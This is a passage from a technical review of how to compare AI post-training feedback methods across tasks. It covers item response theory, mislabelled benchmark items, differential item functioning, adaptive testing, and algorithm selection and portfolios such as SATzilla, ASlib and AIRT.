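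This happened for 874 items, about 5% of those they could analyse. They compared the results with labels from GPT-5.4, which weighed the judgements of several strong models. By these labels, 81% of the flagged items had a wrong or debatable answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong answer once the debatable ones were excluded. GPT-5.4 may make the same mistakes as the strong models whose disagreement led to the flags, so these figures probably make the flagging look somewhat more accurate than it is.

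Wrong labels can create false crossovers. In the hard chat section of RM-Bench, a test of how well models judge answers, the audit flagged 32% of the items. A weaker method could lead there just because it agrees with the wrong labels. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the flagged answers on preference tests, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suspect that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers tuned it too closely to them.

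But a correct item can produce the same pattern if it tests something that models that are weaker overall do better. Many IRT studies drop such items automatically. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, removed every item whose results correlated below 0.1 with the total score. This is sensible for measuring one overall ability, but a team looking for crossovers would be deleting its evidence, so it should read the flagged items before removing any.

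### Models with several abilities

Multidimensional IRT gives each test taker several abilities and each item a discrimination for each of them. With two abilities, the probability of a right answer is

$$P = \sigma(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 - d)$$

where d now stands for the item's difficulty. Let method A have abilities (1, 0) and method B have (0, 1), and suppose a test contains two types of item, all with zero difficulty.

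| Item type | Discriminations | A's success rate | B's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1.5, 0.2) | 82% | 55% |
| Second | (0.2, 1.5) | 55% | 82% |

All four discriminations are positive, yet the ranking of the methods reverses between the two item types. Which method leads overall depends on the mix of items, so an overall lead doesn't show that a method is better in general. If 70% of the items are of the first type, A leads by 74% to 63%, and if 30% are, B leads by the same margin.

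Safety benchmarks appear to measure more than one ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate ability on each of their eight benchmarks for 134 models. One underlying ability explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at about −0.7 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to how readily a model refused.

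A feedback method that makes a model more cautious would therefore tend to do better on HarmBench and worse on OR-Bench-Hard. If two methods differ mainly in caution, their ranks could reverse between the two benchmarks. But the data come from finished products, so they do not show which methods would reverse. The number of abilities is also uncertain, since one standard criterion supported three and a variant supported two.

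Researchers can infer the abilities from the data (the exploratory approach) or specify them in advance (the confirmatory approach). *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) does both with HarmBench. Its exploratory models have between one and ten abilities and use no item labels, while its confirmatory models tie each item to one of three kinds of request or one of seven areas of harm. The exploratory approach can find unexpected structure, but researchers must then guess what each ability means. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) prefers the confirmatory approach because the data can then contradict the proposed structure.

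### Two planning abilities

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, compared estimating a single ability with estimating several, using 1,040 planning problems. They asked eleven open models for a direct answer and for step-by-step reasoning, and they asked most of the models for a solution written with agent software that keeps notes. They counted each combination of model and condition as a separate test taker.

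They tried two ways of combining abilities. In a compensatory model, the abilities add up, so strength in one makes up for weakness in another. In a noncompensatory model, each ability has its own chance of success, and the chances multiply. With abilities of 2 and −2 and zero difficulties, the compensatory model gives a 50% chance of success and the noncompensatory model gives about 10%.

| Version | Loss on held-out answers | Accuracy on held-out answers | AIC | BIC |
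|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ability | 0.357 | 84.7% | 21,245 | 21,460 |
| Two, compensatory | 0.353 | 84.7% | 23,033 | 23,462 |
| Two, noncompensatory | 0.325 | 86.1% | 20,978 | 21,408 |

Lower values of the loss, AIC and BIC are better. AIC and BIC measure how well a model fits, with a penalty for each parameter. Huang and colleagues conclude that planning requires two abilities and that neither can replace the other.

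The BIC column is weak support for this. BIC's penalty grows with the sample size, and the published values imply a sample size of 9, although the table of answers has tens of thousands of cells. With a sample size of 10 or more, BIC would favour one ability. The held-out results are better evidence because they do not depend on the sample size chosen for BIC.

The comparison with the compensatory version is flawed for a different reason, because that version adds the two abilities without giving items separate discriminations. Only the sum of the abilities affects the answers, so a model with one ability could describe any pattern this version can. Its poor results are therefore not evidence against a model like the one in the example of A and B, and strength in one planning ability might well still make up for weakness in the other.

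The experiments are better evidence for two abilities. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning improved the first ability, which concerns what a single action does, but hardly changed the second, which concerns the states that a series of actions can reach. Supplying a correct list of reachable states improved only the second. A feedback method could also improve one ability more than the other, and its apparent value would then depend on how many problems of each kind the test contained.

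### Items that behave differently for different groups

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if two groups with the same ability have different chances of getting it right. The groups could be models trained with DPO and models trained with PPO. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* applies the Mantel–Haenszel test for DIF to families of language models. The test sorts models into bands by total score and compares the groups within each band. If 70% of the DPO models and 50% of the PPO models in one band answer an item correctly, the odds of a correct answer are 2.3 times as high for the DPO models. The test pools these ratios across bands, and a pooled ratio far from 1 indicates DIF.

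The total score includes the items being checked for DIF, so researchers often remove the worst ones, estimate ability again and repeat the check. An item that still shows DIF is not necessarily faulty. A medical question may favour one group because its members know more medicine, which is a second ability.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, measured how such items affect rankings. They compared five model families, including Llama and Qwen, on five benchmarks, after adjusting for 8 to 128 dimensions of ability. They then kept the half of the items with the least DIF and weighted them to preserve the mix of subjects and difficulty. They selected the items using models from one set of owners and ranked models from another, to avoid choosing items that suited the models being ranked.

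The overall rankings barely changed, and at most 4.2% of pairs from different families swapped places. Pairs that had started within one percentage point of each other were much less stable.

| Benchmark | Close pairs that reversed | Same number of items chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
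| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, the original order of two close models predicted their new order only slightly better than chance. Close models from the same family also switched order about 10 points more often than they did with random items on every benchmark except WinoGrande, so differences between families explain only part of the effect. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks.

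Feedback methods applied to one base model often score within a point or two of each other, so their ranking may be just as sensitive to the choice of questions. A DIF analysis of the methods themselves would need many trained models per method, and controlled comparisons so far have rarely included more than a few.

### Checking whether the model fits

A common way to check an IRT model is to hide some of the answers, fit the model to the rest and predict the hidden ones. Fei and colleagues did this with 31,554 multiple-choice items. The Rasch model correctly predicted whether a hidden answer was right 80.9% of the time, compared with 81.6% for the two-parameter model, 82.3% for the four-parameter model and 84.0% for their own model, which covers all the answer options.

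High predictive accuracy doesn't guarantee that an IRT model ranks methods correctly. Most of that accuracy comes from estimating which models are strong and which items are hard. Two feedback methods applied to the same base model may differ on only a few per cent of items, so an IRT model can predict nearly all their answers and still miss a change in their ranking between tasks.

A more useful check compares each method's observed and predicted scores on each task. Suppose the one-ability model predicts 60% for KTO on a task with 400 items, and KTO gets 67%. The standard error is about 2.4 points, so the difference is nearly three standard errors and suggests an interaction. Land and Bikel made a similar comparison by re-estimating each model's ability on each section of their benchmarks. Reward models typically differed from their own averages by 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations, doing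 better on preference tests and worse on factual questions.

Researchers also use summary measures of fit, such as the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA). By convention, an RMSEA below 0.05 means a good fit and one above 0.10 a poor fit. Li, Tang and colleagues fitted one ability to each of five benchmarks separately and found values between 0.04 and 0.07. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a single factor to all eight of their safety benchmarks and found a value of 0.32. One ability may therefore be adequate within a benchmark but not across several.

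A flexible model can also fit existing data well by fitting the noise in it. *AI Cartography* compared six structures on the results of more than 4,000 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The most flexible structure had the best RMSEA, at 0.04, but predicted held-out answers much less accurately than a bifactor model, which has one general ability and an independent extra ability for each benchmark. Given one right and one wrong answer, the bifactor model assigned the right one a higher probability of being correct 95% of the time, compared with 77% for the most flexible structure and 90% for a single general ability. The bifactor model is a natural choice for comparing methods because its general ability corresponds to a method's overall strength and its extra abilities correspond to the method-by-task interaction.

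### Shorter tests

IRT can also make testing cheaper. In the two-parameter model, the information that one item gives about ability is

$$I = a^2 P(1 - P)$$

An item with discrimination 2 provides 1 unit of information when the chance of success is 50%, but 0.19 when the chance is 95%. The standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total information, so 25 items with 1 unit each give a standard error of 0.2.

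An adaptive test chooses each item to suit the current estimate of a model's ability. The system of Li, Tang and colleagues starts from an ability of 0, chooses at random among the five most informative items left, updates the estimate after each answer and stops when the standard error is small enough. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it used 41 items on average instead of 5,600. Its estimates differed from those based on the whole test by an average of 0.157, on a scale where models' abilities ranged from about −3 to 3. Models trained from the same base with different feedback methods could easily differ by less than that.

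Much of the saving comes from testing fewer items, however they are chosen. With about ten items, the adaptive tests of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated three safety benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than random selection. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

The larger risk for a team is that the items are chosen to measure a single ability. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues replaced a short truthfulness test with an equally long test drawn from all the benchmarks, the correlation between estimated and full rankings on TruthfulQA fell from 0.73 to 0.60. A team that suspects an interaction should set aside a fixed number of items for each task and give every method the same items.

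### The case for a single scale

Scores on very different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model that is good at mathematics is therefore usually good at coding too.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used this regularity to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It fitted the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks instead of single items, with one capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. The method can compare models that never took the same test, as long as scores from other models link their tests. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variance on average. The capability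 estimates also predicted the length of the tasks each model could complete, measured by how long people take to do them.

One number did not explain every score, as Claude models scored higher than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. In a related analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one component captured about half the variance in scores. A second, barely significant component separated Claude models from OpenAI's, with Claude models relatively strong at agent tasks and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The main component has two possible explanations in the analysis. One underlying ability may improve everything, or developers may work on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

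These correlations show that benchmarks mostly rank models similarly, but they don't show that benchmarks would rank feedback methods similarly, so they don't justify comparing those methods by an aggregate score. The models in these studies differ enormously in size, training and release date, and Epoch AI itself notes that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Models trained from one base model with different feedback methods share most of its general ability, so a comparison of the methods depends on the smaller differences that remain.

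Suppose a model's score on a task is the sum of its general ability and an independent part specific to that task. If general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points across all models and the task-specific part has a standard deviation of 4, the correlation between scores on two tasks is 100/(100 + 16), or 0.86. Among methods applied to one base model, suppose the standard deviation of general ability is only 2 points, while that of the task-specific part is still 4. The correlation then falls to 4/(4 + 16), or 0.20.

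These numbers are invented, but in the study by Spangher and colleagues, the correlation between training tasks fell in a similar way when only the best methods for summaries were compared. The specific part could also be smaller among methods than among models, which would make the rankings of methods more consistent than in the example. Only comparisons of methods on the same base model can settle this. *AI Cartography* found that training after pretraining could move scores on different benchmarks in opposite directions, which is some evidence that such training has specific effects.

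### Few test takers, many of them related

An exam board may have thousands of candidates and a hundred questions, whereas AI studies usually have thousands of questions and at most a few hundred models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of fitting IRT models across 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. The classical method did not scale to large benchmarks. The faster methods did, but their rankings and item estimates could be unreliable when there were few AI models or when abilities were not normally distributed.

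The mislabel audit gives a rough idea of how many models are needed to find wrong labels. When Land and Bikel used all 114 models, 98% of the 100 items they found most suspicious had wrong labels. The share fell to 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven. Most comparisons of feedback methods have closer to seven trained models per base model than 114. Asking the same model each question many times does not help much because, as Takayama and Shimizu note, it reduces the noise in that model's answers but does not add another test taker.

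Related models also provide less information than the same number of independent models. Many leaderboard entries are slightly altered copies of a few base models, and they tend to make the same mistakes. Land and Bikel excluded models whose right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more with another model's. A study of DPO, IPO and KTO on one SFT model could lose most of its models under that rule. An analysis that treats such models as independent will underestimate uncertainty.

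Estimated item parameters also depend on which models answer the items. An item's difficulty and discrimination should be the same for any group of test takers, apart from the choice of scale, but only if the IRT model is correct. A question that separates small models from large ones may not separate DPO from PPO, since the two comparisons can involve different abilities. Li, Tang and colleagues found that their item parameters carried over reasonably well to new families and newer models. This is encouraging for ranking models, but it does not show whether the parameters suit several methods applied to one model.

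The last difficulty is deciding what to attribute an estimated ability to. An agent's estimated ability partly reflects its scaffold, according to a textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab. Likewise, the estimated ability of a model trained with DPO reflects more than DPO, so a joint model for an alignment study has to separate the method's effect from the rest. Some research on algorithm selection reverses the roles, treating algorithms as items and datasets as test takers.

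## Choosing a method for each task: algorithm selection and portfolios

If different feedback methods are best on different tasks, a team could choose a method for each task instead of always using the one with the highest average score. Computer scientists call this algorithm selection and have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with programs that solve logic and planning problems. They have developed ways to measure how much choosing well improves results. In published tests, it often reduced running times greatly but only slightly improved machine-learning accuracy, which is closer to what alignment researchers measure.

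### Rice's selection problem

In 1976 the computer scientist John Rice set out the parts of the algorithm selection problem. They apply to feedback methods as well as to logic programs.

| Part | For logic programs | For feedback methods |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Formulas to solve | Training tasks |
| Features | Number of variables, results of short trial runs | Amount of preference data, success rate of the starting model |
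| Algorithms | Solvers | PPO, DPO, KTO, GRPO |
| Performance | Running time | Score of the trained model |

A selector S is a rule that takes a problem's features and returns an algorithm. If f(t) stands for the features of task t, the aim is to find the selector with the highest expected score

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\,y(S(f(t)),\,t)\,\right]$$

over the tasks the team will face. Bischl, Kerschke and colleagues (2015), in *ASlib*, distinguish this from the simpler problem of finding one algorithm for a whole set of problems. A team that picks the method with the highest aggregate score is solving the simpler problem, because its selector ignores the features and always returns the same method.

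### What no-free-lunch theorems imply

People often cite the no-free-lunch theorems as proof that no method can be best everywhere. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known versions in 1997 for search algorithms, which look for a good option by trying one after another. All search algorithms that never try an option twice perform equally well when their performance is averaged over every possible way of assigning values to the options.

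For example, suppose there are two options, each either good or bad. That makes four possible problems: both are good, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is. An algorithm that starts with the first option finds a good one immediately on two of the four problems, and so does an algorithm that starts with the second. But if the first option is good more often in practice, the first algorithm is better.

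The theorems imply that a selector can help only if its features predict which method will do well on the tasks it meets. They don't show that PPO and DPO are equally good on the tasks developers care about, or that each must win somewhere. One algorithm can match or beat another on every problem in a realistic collection. Bischl and colleagues call the weaker one dominated and see no reason to keep it.

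### The single best and the virtual best

The single best is the method with the best average, and the virtual best is an imaginary chooser that picks the best method for every task. The gap between them is the most that a selector could gain. The share of the gap that a selector closes is

$$\frac{\text{selector} - \text{single best}}{\text{virtual best} - \text{single best}}$$

where each term is an average score. A value of 1 means perfect choices, 0 means no gain over the single best, and a negative value means that the team should have ignored the selector. Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff (2018), in *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017*, reverse the scale, so 0 is perfect there.

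The gap can be large in propositional satisfiability (SAT), where a solver looks for true and false values for the variables that make a logical formula true. In one track of the 2014 SAT Competition, the best of 35 solvers solved 77% of 300 formulas. According to Bischl and colleagues, choosing the best solver for each formula would have solved 92%. A selector that solved 86% would have closed 60% of the gap between those two results.

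### SATzilla and ASlib

Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011) built *SATzilla*, one of the first selectors to win major competitions. They ran every solver on a set of training formulas, computed features of each formula, and fitted a regression for each solver that predicts the logarithm of its running time from those features. They also dropped some solvers, which can improve results because a selector with imperfect predictions sometimes picks a bad one.

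SATzilla handles a new formula in three steps:

1. It runs one or two solvers for a few seconds in case the formula is easy.
2. It computes the features, which usually takes about three seconds. If this fails or takes more than a minute, it uses a fixed backup solver.
3. It predicts every solver's running time and runs the one with the shortest prediction.

On a mixture of random, hand-made and industrial formulas, SATzilla took 159 seconds of processor time on average, compared with 389 for the best single solver. It also solved 20% more formulas within 20 minutes. On industrial formulas alone, it was only about 23% faster than the best single solver. Computing the features for these formulas took 14 seconds on average, and more than 15% of the test formulas reached the time limit for that step.

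Predicting solvers' running times has an advantage over predicting only which solver will be fastest. If two solvers are almost equally fast, choosing the slower one wastes almost no time, but a program trained only to pick the fastest is penalized equally for every mistake. For the same reason, a selector for feedback methods should predict how far apart the methods' scores will be.

Collecting the data takes a lot of processor time. *Frugal Algorithm Selection* (2024) notes that some collections took more than 100 days, and a few up to three years. ASlib, a public library, stores the performance of every algorithm on every problem in each collection, along with the problems' features and a fixed split into training and test data. Researchers can then test a selector by looking up results instead of running solvers. ASlib contained 17 collections in the version that Bischl and colleagues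 described and 44 by 2024.

They tried seven simple selectors on the 17 collections. The best one predicted running times with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. It closed 65% of the gap on average, with results on individual collections ranging from 1% to 91%. The weakest grouped similar problems and used one solver for each group. It closed 22% of the gap on average and did worse than the single best solver on three collections. Most of the data came from papers that had already reported success with selection, so these averages are probably optimistic. *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018) adds that different selection techniques work best on different collections, so a team also has to choose a selector that suits its own problems.

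The size of the gap depends heavily on what researchers measure. Lindauer and colleagues report how many times better the virtual best was than the single best in each competition dataset, including these:

| Problems | Measure | Algorithms | Number of problems | Improvement factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint problems (PROTEUS-2014) | Time | 22 | 4,021 | 413 |
| Logic with quantifiers (QBF-2016) | Time | 24 | 825 | 265 |
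| SAT (SAT12-ALL) | Time | 31 | 1,614 | 30 |
| Constraint problems (CSP-Minizinc-Obj-2016) | Solution quality | 8 | 100 | 1.7 |
| Classification (OpenML-Weka-2017) | Accuracy | 30 | 105 | 1.02 |

The factors in the first and last rows are hard to compare because running times can differ by orders of magnitude, and a common convention counts a timeout as ten times the time limit, while accuracy cannot exceed 100%. If the single best method had an accuracy of 85%, a factor of 1.02 would raise it to 86.7%. That would remove about 11% of the errors. Some teams would value this, but only a perfect selector would achieve it.

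### Two model sizes as two problems

The GSM8K results in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* are a small example of algorithm selection if we treat the two base model sizes as two problems.

| Method | 1.5B | 7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | **54.36** | 76.42 | 65.4 |
| DPO | 49.08 | 83.85 | 66.5 |
| IPO | 52.24 | 81.35 | **66.8** |
| KTO | 51.15 | 80.21 | 65.7 |
| SimPO | 38.67 | **85.82** | 62.2 |
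| Virtual best | 54.36 | 85.82 | 70.1 |

IPO is the single best method because it has the highest average of the five, although it ranks second at 1.5B and third at 7B. The virtual best, which takes the top method at each size, averages 3.3 points higher than IPO. It uses SFT at 1.5B and SimPO at 7B, even though SimPO has the lowest average of the five.

A selector that used SFT for small models and DPO for large ones would average 69.1 and close 70% of the gap. One that made the worst choices, SimPO at 1.5B and SFT at 7B, would average 57.5. That is 9.3 points below IPO, a loss almost three times as large as the gain from perfect selection.

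The example also depends on the strict scoring rule. Under the study's flexible rule, DPO replaces SimPO as the best method for the 7B models. If the 1.5B scores stay the same, IPO still has the best average, but the gap shrinks from 3.3 points to 2.0.

### How noise inflates the virtual best

The virtual best takes the highest score on each task, so noise inflates it. Suppose five methods are equally good on every task and each score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the five scores is then 2.3 points too high on average. Noise also inflates the score of the single best, but by less, because averaging over tasks cancels some of it.

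| Number of tasks | Inflation of the virtual best | Inflation of the single best | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

A selector could gain nothing here, yet the apparent gap grows as the team adds tasks.

Held-out runs correct this. The team trains each method at least twice on each task with different seeds, picks the best method from one run and scores that choice with another. Luck in the first run cannot raise the score in the second, so in this example the apparent gap would average zero. The two runs need different test questions, or a set of questions that happens to suit one method would favour it both times. When the methods differ, the corrected virtual best is somewhat too low, because a noisy first run sometimes picks the wrong method. It is still a fair estimate of what a team would get by trying each method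 once and keeping the winner.

This correction isn't possible for the two-size example because the 7B scores effectively come from one run per method. SFT's lead over IPO at 1.5B and SimPO's lead over DPO at 7B are both about 2 points, or less than 1.5 standard errors, so some of the 3.3-point gap is probably due to chance.

The inflation can be much worse when the selector chooses separately for each question. *BridgeRouter* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) chose among seven models of brain signals, each adapted to read muscle or heart signals. On the task of detecting moments when a person's walking freezes, the single best model had an accuracy of 69.9% (averaged over the two possible answers), and the virtual best had 99.96%. But seven independent coin flips would include the right answer 99.2% of the time, so much of this gap may come from lucky guesses that no selector could predict.

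The selector reached 81.4%, which closed 38% of the gap. On a second task, telling sleep from waking, it closed 20%. The first result may overestimate performance on new patients, because the same person's data could appear in both the training and test sets. In the sleep task, each person's data appeared in only one part of the split.

### What each method adds to a portfolio

A portfolio is the set of methods from which a selector can choose. A method with a poor average can still be valuable in a portfolio if it does well where the others fail. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, divides the credit among the methods. If methods are added to an empty portfolio one at a time, a method's Shapley value is the amount by which adding it raises the virtual best, averaged over every possible order.

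As a small example, we can measure the gains of SFT, IPO and SimPO in the two-size table over the model with no further training, which averages 53.5.

| Method | Gain when added first | Gain when added last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11.9 | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| IPO | 13.3 | 0 | 6.0 |
| SimPO | 8.8 | 2.2 | 4.8 |

The Shapley values add up to 16.6, the gain from having all three methods. SFT's value is 5.8, the average of what it adds across the six orders in which the methods can join the portfolio. It adds 11.9 in the two orders where it comes first, 1.1 in the two where it comes last, 1.1 when it follows only IPO, and 7.8 when it follows only SimPO.

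IPO has the highest Shapley value, even though a portfolio that already contains SFT and SimPO gains nothing from it. A team that kept the two methods with the highest Shapley values would choose IPO and SFT, which have a virtual best of 67.9, compared with 70.1 for SFT and SimPO. Shapley values divide credit among all the methods in the set, so they can mislead a team choosing which few to keep.

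Instance space analysis, which Kate Smith-Miles and colleagues developed from Rice's framework, shows where each method is useful. It places problems on a two-dimensional map according to their features, so that similar problems lie close together, and marks how well each algorithm did on each one. The region where an algorithm does well is its footprint. A map of training tasks might show, for instance, that GRPO's footprint covers tasks where the starting model sometimes succeeds. Empty areas show which kinds of task researchers have not tested. The map's usefulness depends on the features chosen, and three training tasks would give only three points, too few to show a footprint.

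### AIRT: datasets as test takers

Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles (2023), in *Comprehensive Algorithm Portfolio Evaluation using Item Response Theory*, study algorithms' strengths and weaknesses without using dataset features. Their framework, algorithmic item response theory (AIRT), needs only a matrix of each algorithm's score on each dataset. It treats each dataset as a test taker and each algorithm as an item, which reverses the usual roles. IRT estimates more properties for an item than for a test taker, so the reversal describes each algorithm more fully.

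A dataset's "ability" becomes its easiness, because easy datasets receive high scores from most algorithms. Its difficulty δ is the negative of that. AIRT converts each score to log-odds, written z, by comparing it with the highest possible score. For a given algorithm, the expected value is

$$z = \frac{L - \delta}{\gamma}$$

and the actual values scatter around it. Here L is the algorithm's difficulty limit and γ controls how quickly its scores change with difficulty. AIRT derives three measures of each algorithm:

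- **Difficulty limit.** This is L, the difficulty at which the algorithm's typical score is half the maximum. For most algorithms, a higher limit means that the algorithm copes with harder datasets.
- **Anomalousness.** An algorithm is anomalous if its discrimination is negative. Then γ is negative too, and the algorithm does better on harder datasets.
- **Consistency.** This is 1 divided by the size of the discrimination, ignoring its sign.

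Three hypothetical algorithms show how the first two measures work. A has L = 1 and γ = 1, B has L = 0.5 and γ = 3, and C has L = 1 and γ = −2.

| Algorithm | Easy dataset (δ = −1) | Medium (δ = 0) | Hard (δ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 73% | 27% |
| B | 62% | 54% | 38% |
| C | 27% | 38% | 62% |

Neither A nor B is anomalous, but their scores cross because A's fall faster as datasets get harder. AIRT can therefore represent crossovers that standard IRT with one ability rules out. C, which is anomalous, has the same difficulty limit as A, but it scores above 50% only on datasets harder than that limit rather than easier ones.

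Examiners usually revise or remove items with negative discrimination. In AIRT, removing such an item would discard an algorithm that succeeds where most others fail, and that algorithm may be the most useful addition to a portfolio. The existing fitting procedure could not handle these items because it took the logarithms of the discrimination and γ separately, and negative numbers have no real logarithm. Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles changed the procedure to require only that the two have the same sign.

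The consistency measure is harder to interpret. Oldfield, Kandanaarachchi and colleagues (2024), in *An Item Response Theory-based R Module for Algorithm Portfolio Analysis*, describe a highly consistent algorithm as one that performs similarly whatever the difficulty of the dataset. But if the easiness scale has a standard deviation of 1, the fitting formulas reduce consistency to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho^2} - 1}$$

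where ρ is the correlation between the algorithm's log-odds scores and the estimated easiness of the datasets. An algorithm whose scores swing widely for reasons unrelated to difficulty also has a low correlation, so it too counts as consistent. A team should plot the scores before concluding that a method is reliable.

### AIRT on 30 classification algorithms

The main case study applied AIRT to the OpenML-Weka data, which covers 30 classification algorithms and 105 datasets. None of the algorithms was anomalous. Random forests had the highest difficulty limit, at 2.06. The OLM algorithm had by far the highest consistency, at 3.77, but the lowest difficulty limit, at −1.18. The model also fitted OLM worst, which suggests that its scores were scattered as well as low.

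AIRT finds each algorithm's strengths by fitting a smooth curve of its scores against difficulty and marking where that curve is higher than all the others. Only six of the 30 algorithms had the highest curve at any point. Random forests had the highest curve for 41% of the datasets, LMT (which combines decision trees with logistic regression) for 28%, and a boosted decision tree for 27%. Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles also counted curves within 0.01 of the highest, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by that measure LMT was good enough for 90% of the datasets. A user could therefore choose LMT almost every time and lose very little, which is consistent with the improvement factor of only 1.02 for these data.

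The algorithms that have a strength somewhere form the AIRT portfolio. The study compared it with portfolios made from the algorithms with the highest Shapley values and from those with the best average performance. The measure was how far the best member of each portfolio fell short, on average, of the best of all the algorithms on held-out problems. With five algorithms in each portfolio, AIRT had the smallest shortfall in eight of ten collections. Some of the results were:

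| Collection | AIRT | Shapley | Best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenML-Weka | **0.0553** | 0.0631 | 0.0556 |
| PROTEUS-2014 | **293** | 648 | 1,125 |
| BNSL-2016 | **1,210** | 1,448 | 2,030 |
| ASP-POTASSCO | 78.0 | 92.7 | **77.8** |
| SAT11-INDU | 882 | **826** | 855 |

AIRT and the best-average portfolio effectively tied on the Weka data. Even the single best algorithm was only about 2% behind the virtual best in the competition data, so the Weka shortfalls are probably not measured in plain accuracy and are useful only for comparing the portfolios. AIRT did better when the algorithms differed more. On SAT11-INDU, where most algorithms had similar curves, the uncertainties of the three portfolios overlapped.

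All these comparisons assume that the best method in each portfolio is chosen for every task, but AIRT cannot make that choice in advance. It estimates a dataset's difficulty from the algorithms' scores on that dataset, so a team with a new task would have to try several methods before it knew where the task belonged on the scale. AIRT can still shorten the list of methods worth trying.

AIRT's single difficulty scale is also a serious limitation for alignment research. If a coding task and a safety task are equally difficult for most methods, AIRT predicts the same ranking of methods on both. Researchers can use it to identify methods that do well on hard tasks, but not methods that do well on coding tasks in particular.

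### When every trial is a training run

A solver can attempt thousands of formulas, but comparing alignment methods across training tasks requires a separate training run for each pairing of method and task. This is affordable for small models. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* used about 235 GPU-hours for roughly 240 runs, at an estimated cost of $705. At the same cost per run, eight methods on 100 training tasks with three seeds each would take 2,400 runs and about $7,000. Larger models or longer training would cost far more.

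Trials on small models help only if the ranking carries over to large ones. Among the five methods in the two-size example, the rank correlation between 1.5B and 7B was −0.9. With flexible scoring at 7B it was −0.3, so the 1.5B ranking would still not help a team choose a method at 7B. The study therefore recommends testing methods at the size the team will deploy.

A team also has few tasks to learn a rule from. The competition datasets contained between 100 and 9,720 problems each, while comparisons of feedback methods rarely cover more than a few training tasks. If method A wins on two tasks and method B on a third, and a researcher records ten random yes-or-no features of each task, there is a 94% chance that at least one feature perfectly separates A's tasks from B's. With 20 tasks, such a coincidence would be extremely unlikely. The two-size example has the same problem, because the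 7B runs used LoRA and the 1.5B runs did not. Those two columns give no basis for deciding whether a selector should use SimPO for large models or for models trained with LoRA.

The performance measure should also account for the resources each method uses. At 1.5B, SGRPO beat SFT by 3.6 points but took about six times as long. At 0.5B, it scored slightly below the best offline methods and used 46 times the resources. A selector trained only on scores would recommend SGRPO at 1.5B even to a team without the resources to run it.

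Short trials at full size avoid the problem of scale. In algorithm selection, the results of such trials are known as probing features, and SATzilla relied on them. Training eight methods for 30% of the full length takes as much compute as 2.4 complete runs, and finishing the leader brings the total to 3.1, compared with 8 for training every method fully. But this works only if early rankings of the methods predict the final ones, and Mahadik and colleagues tested that only for different settings of DPO.

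Sometimes splitting the budget over several runs is better than trying to pick the right method. Dinu, Vermetten and Doerr (2026), in *Similarity-based Portfolio Construction for Black-box Optimization*, tested four algorithms that search for the best input to an unknown function and whose results vary from run to run. Choosing the best algorithm for each function improved on the single best algorithm overall by 4.6% on average. A simple selector, which used whatever had worked on the ten most similar functions, did 0.3% worse than the single best algorithm. A fixed plan that split the same budget among several runs did 15.7% better than the single best algorithm.

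Part of the benefit comes from having several chances at a lucky run. In optimisation, the value of the function shows immediately which run did best. A team training language models would need a reliable held-out test to identify its best model, and dividing one training budget into shorter runs could make every model worse. But a team that has the budget for several full runs may gain as much from repeating one method as from finding the best one. If scores vary between seeds as much as DPO's did in the five-seed experiment at 1.5B, the best of four runs will be about 2.3 points above the average. That is a large part of the 3.3-point gap between IPO and the virtual best, provided the lucky model's advantage holds on new questions.

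A team could also train one model with each of several methods and choose among the finished models for each prompt. Piao and colleagues use the single best model by default and switch only when the predicted improvement exceeds a threshold set on validation data. Choosing for each prompt gives the selector more data to learn from, because a team with only three training tasks may have thousands of prompts. The team still has to train several models, and the selector can help only if a prompt contains some sign of which model will answer it better.

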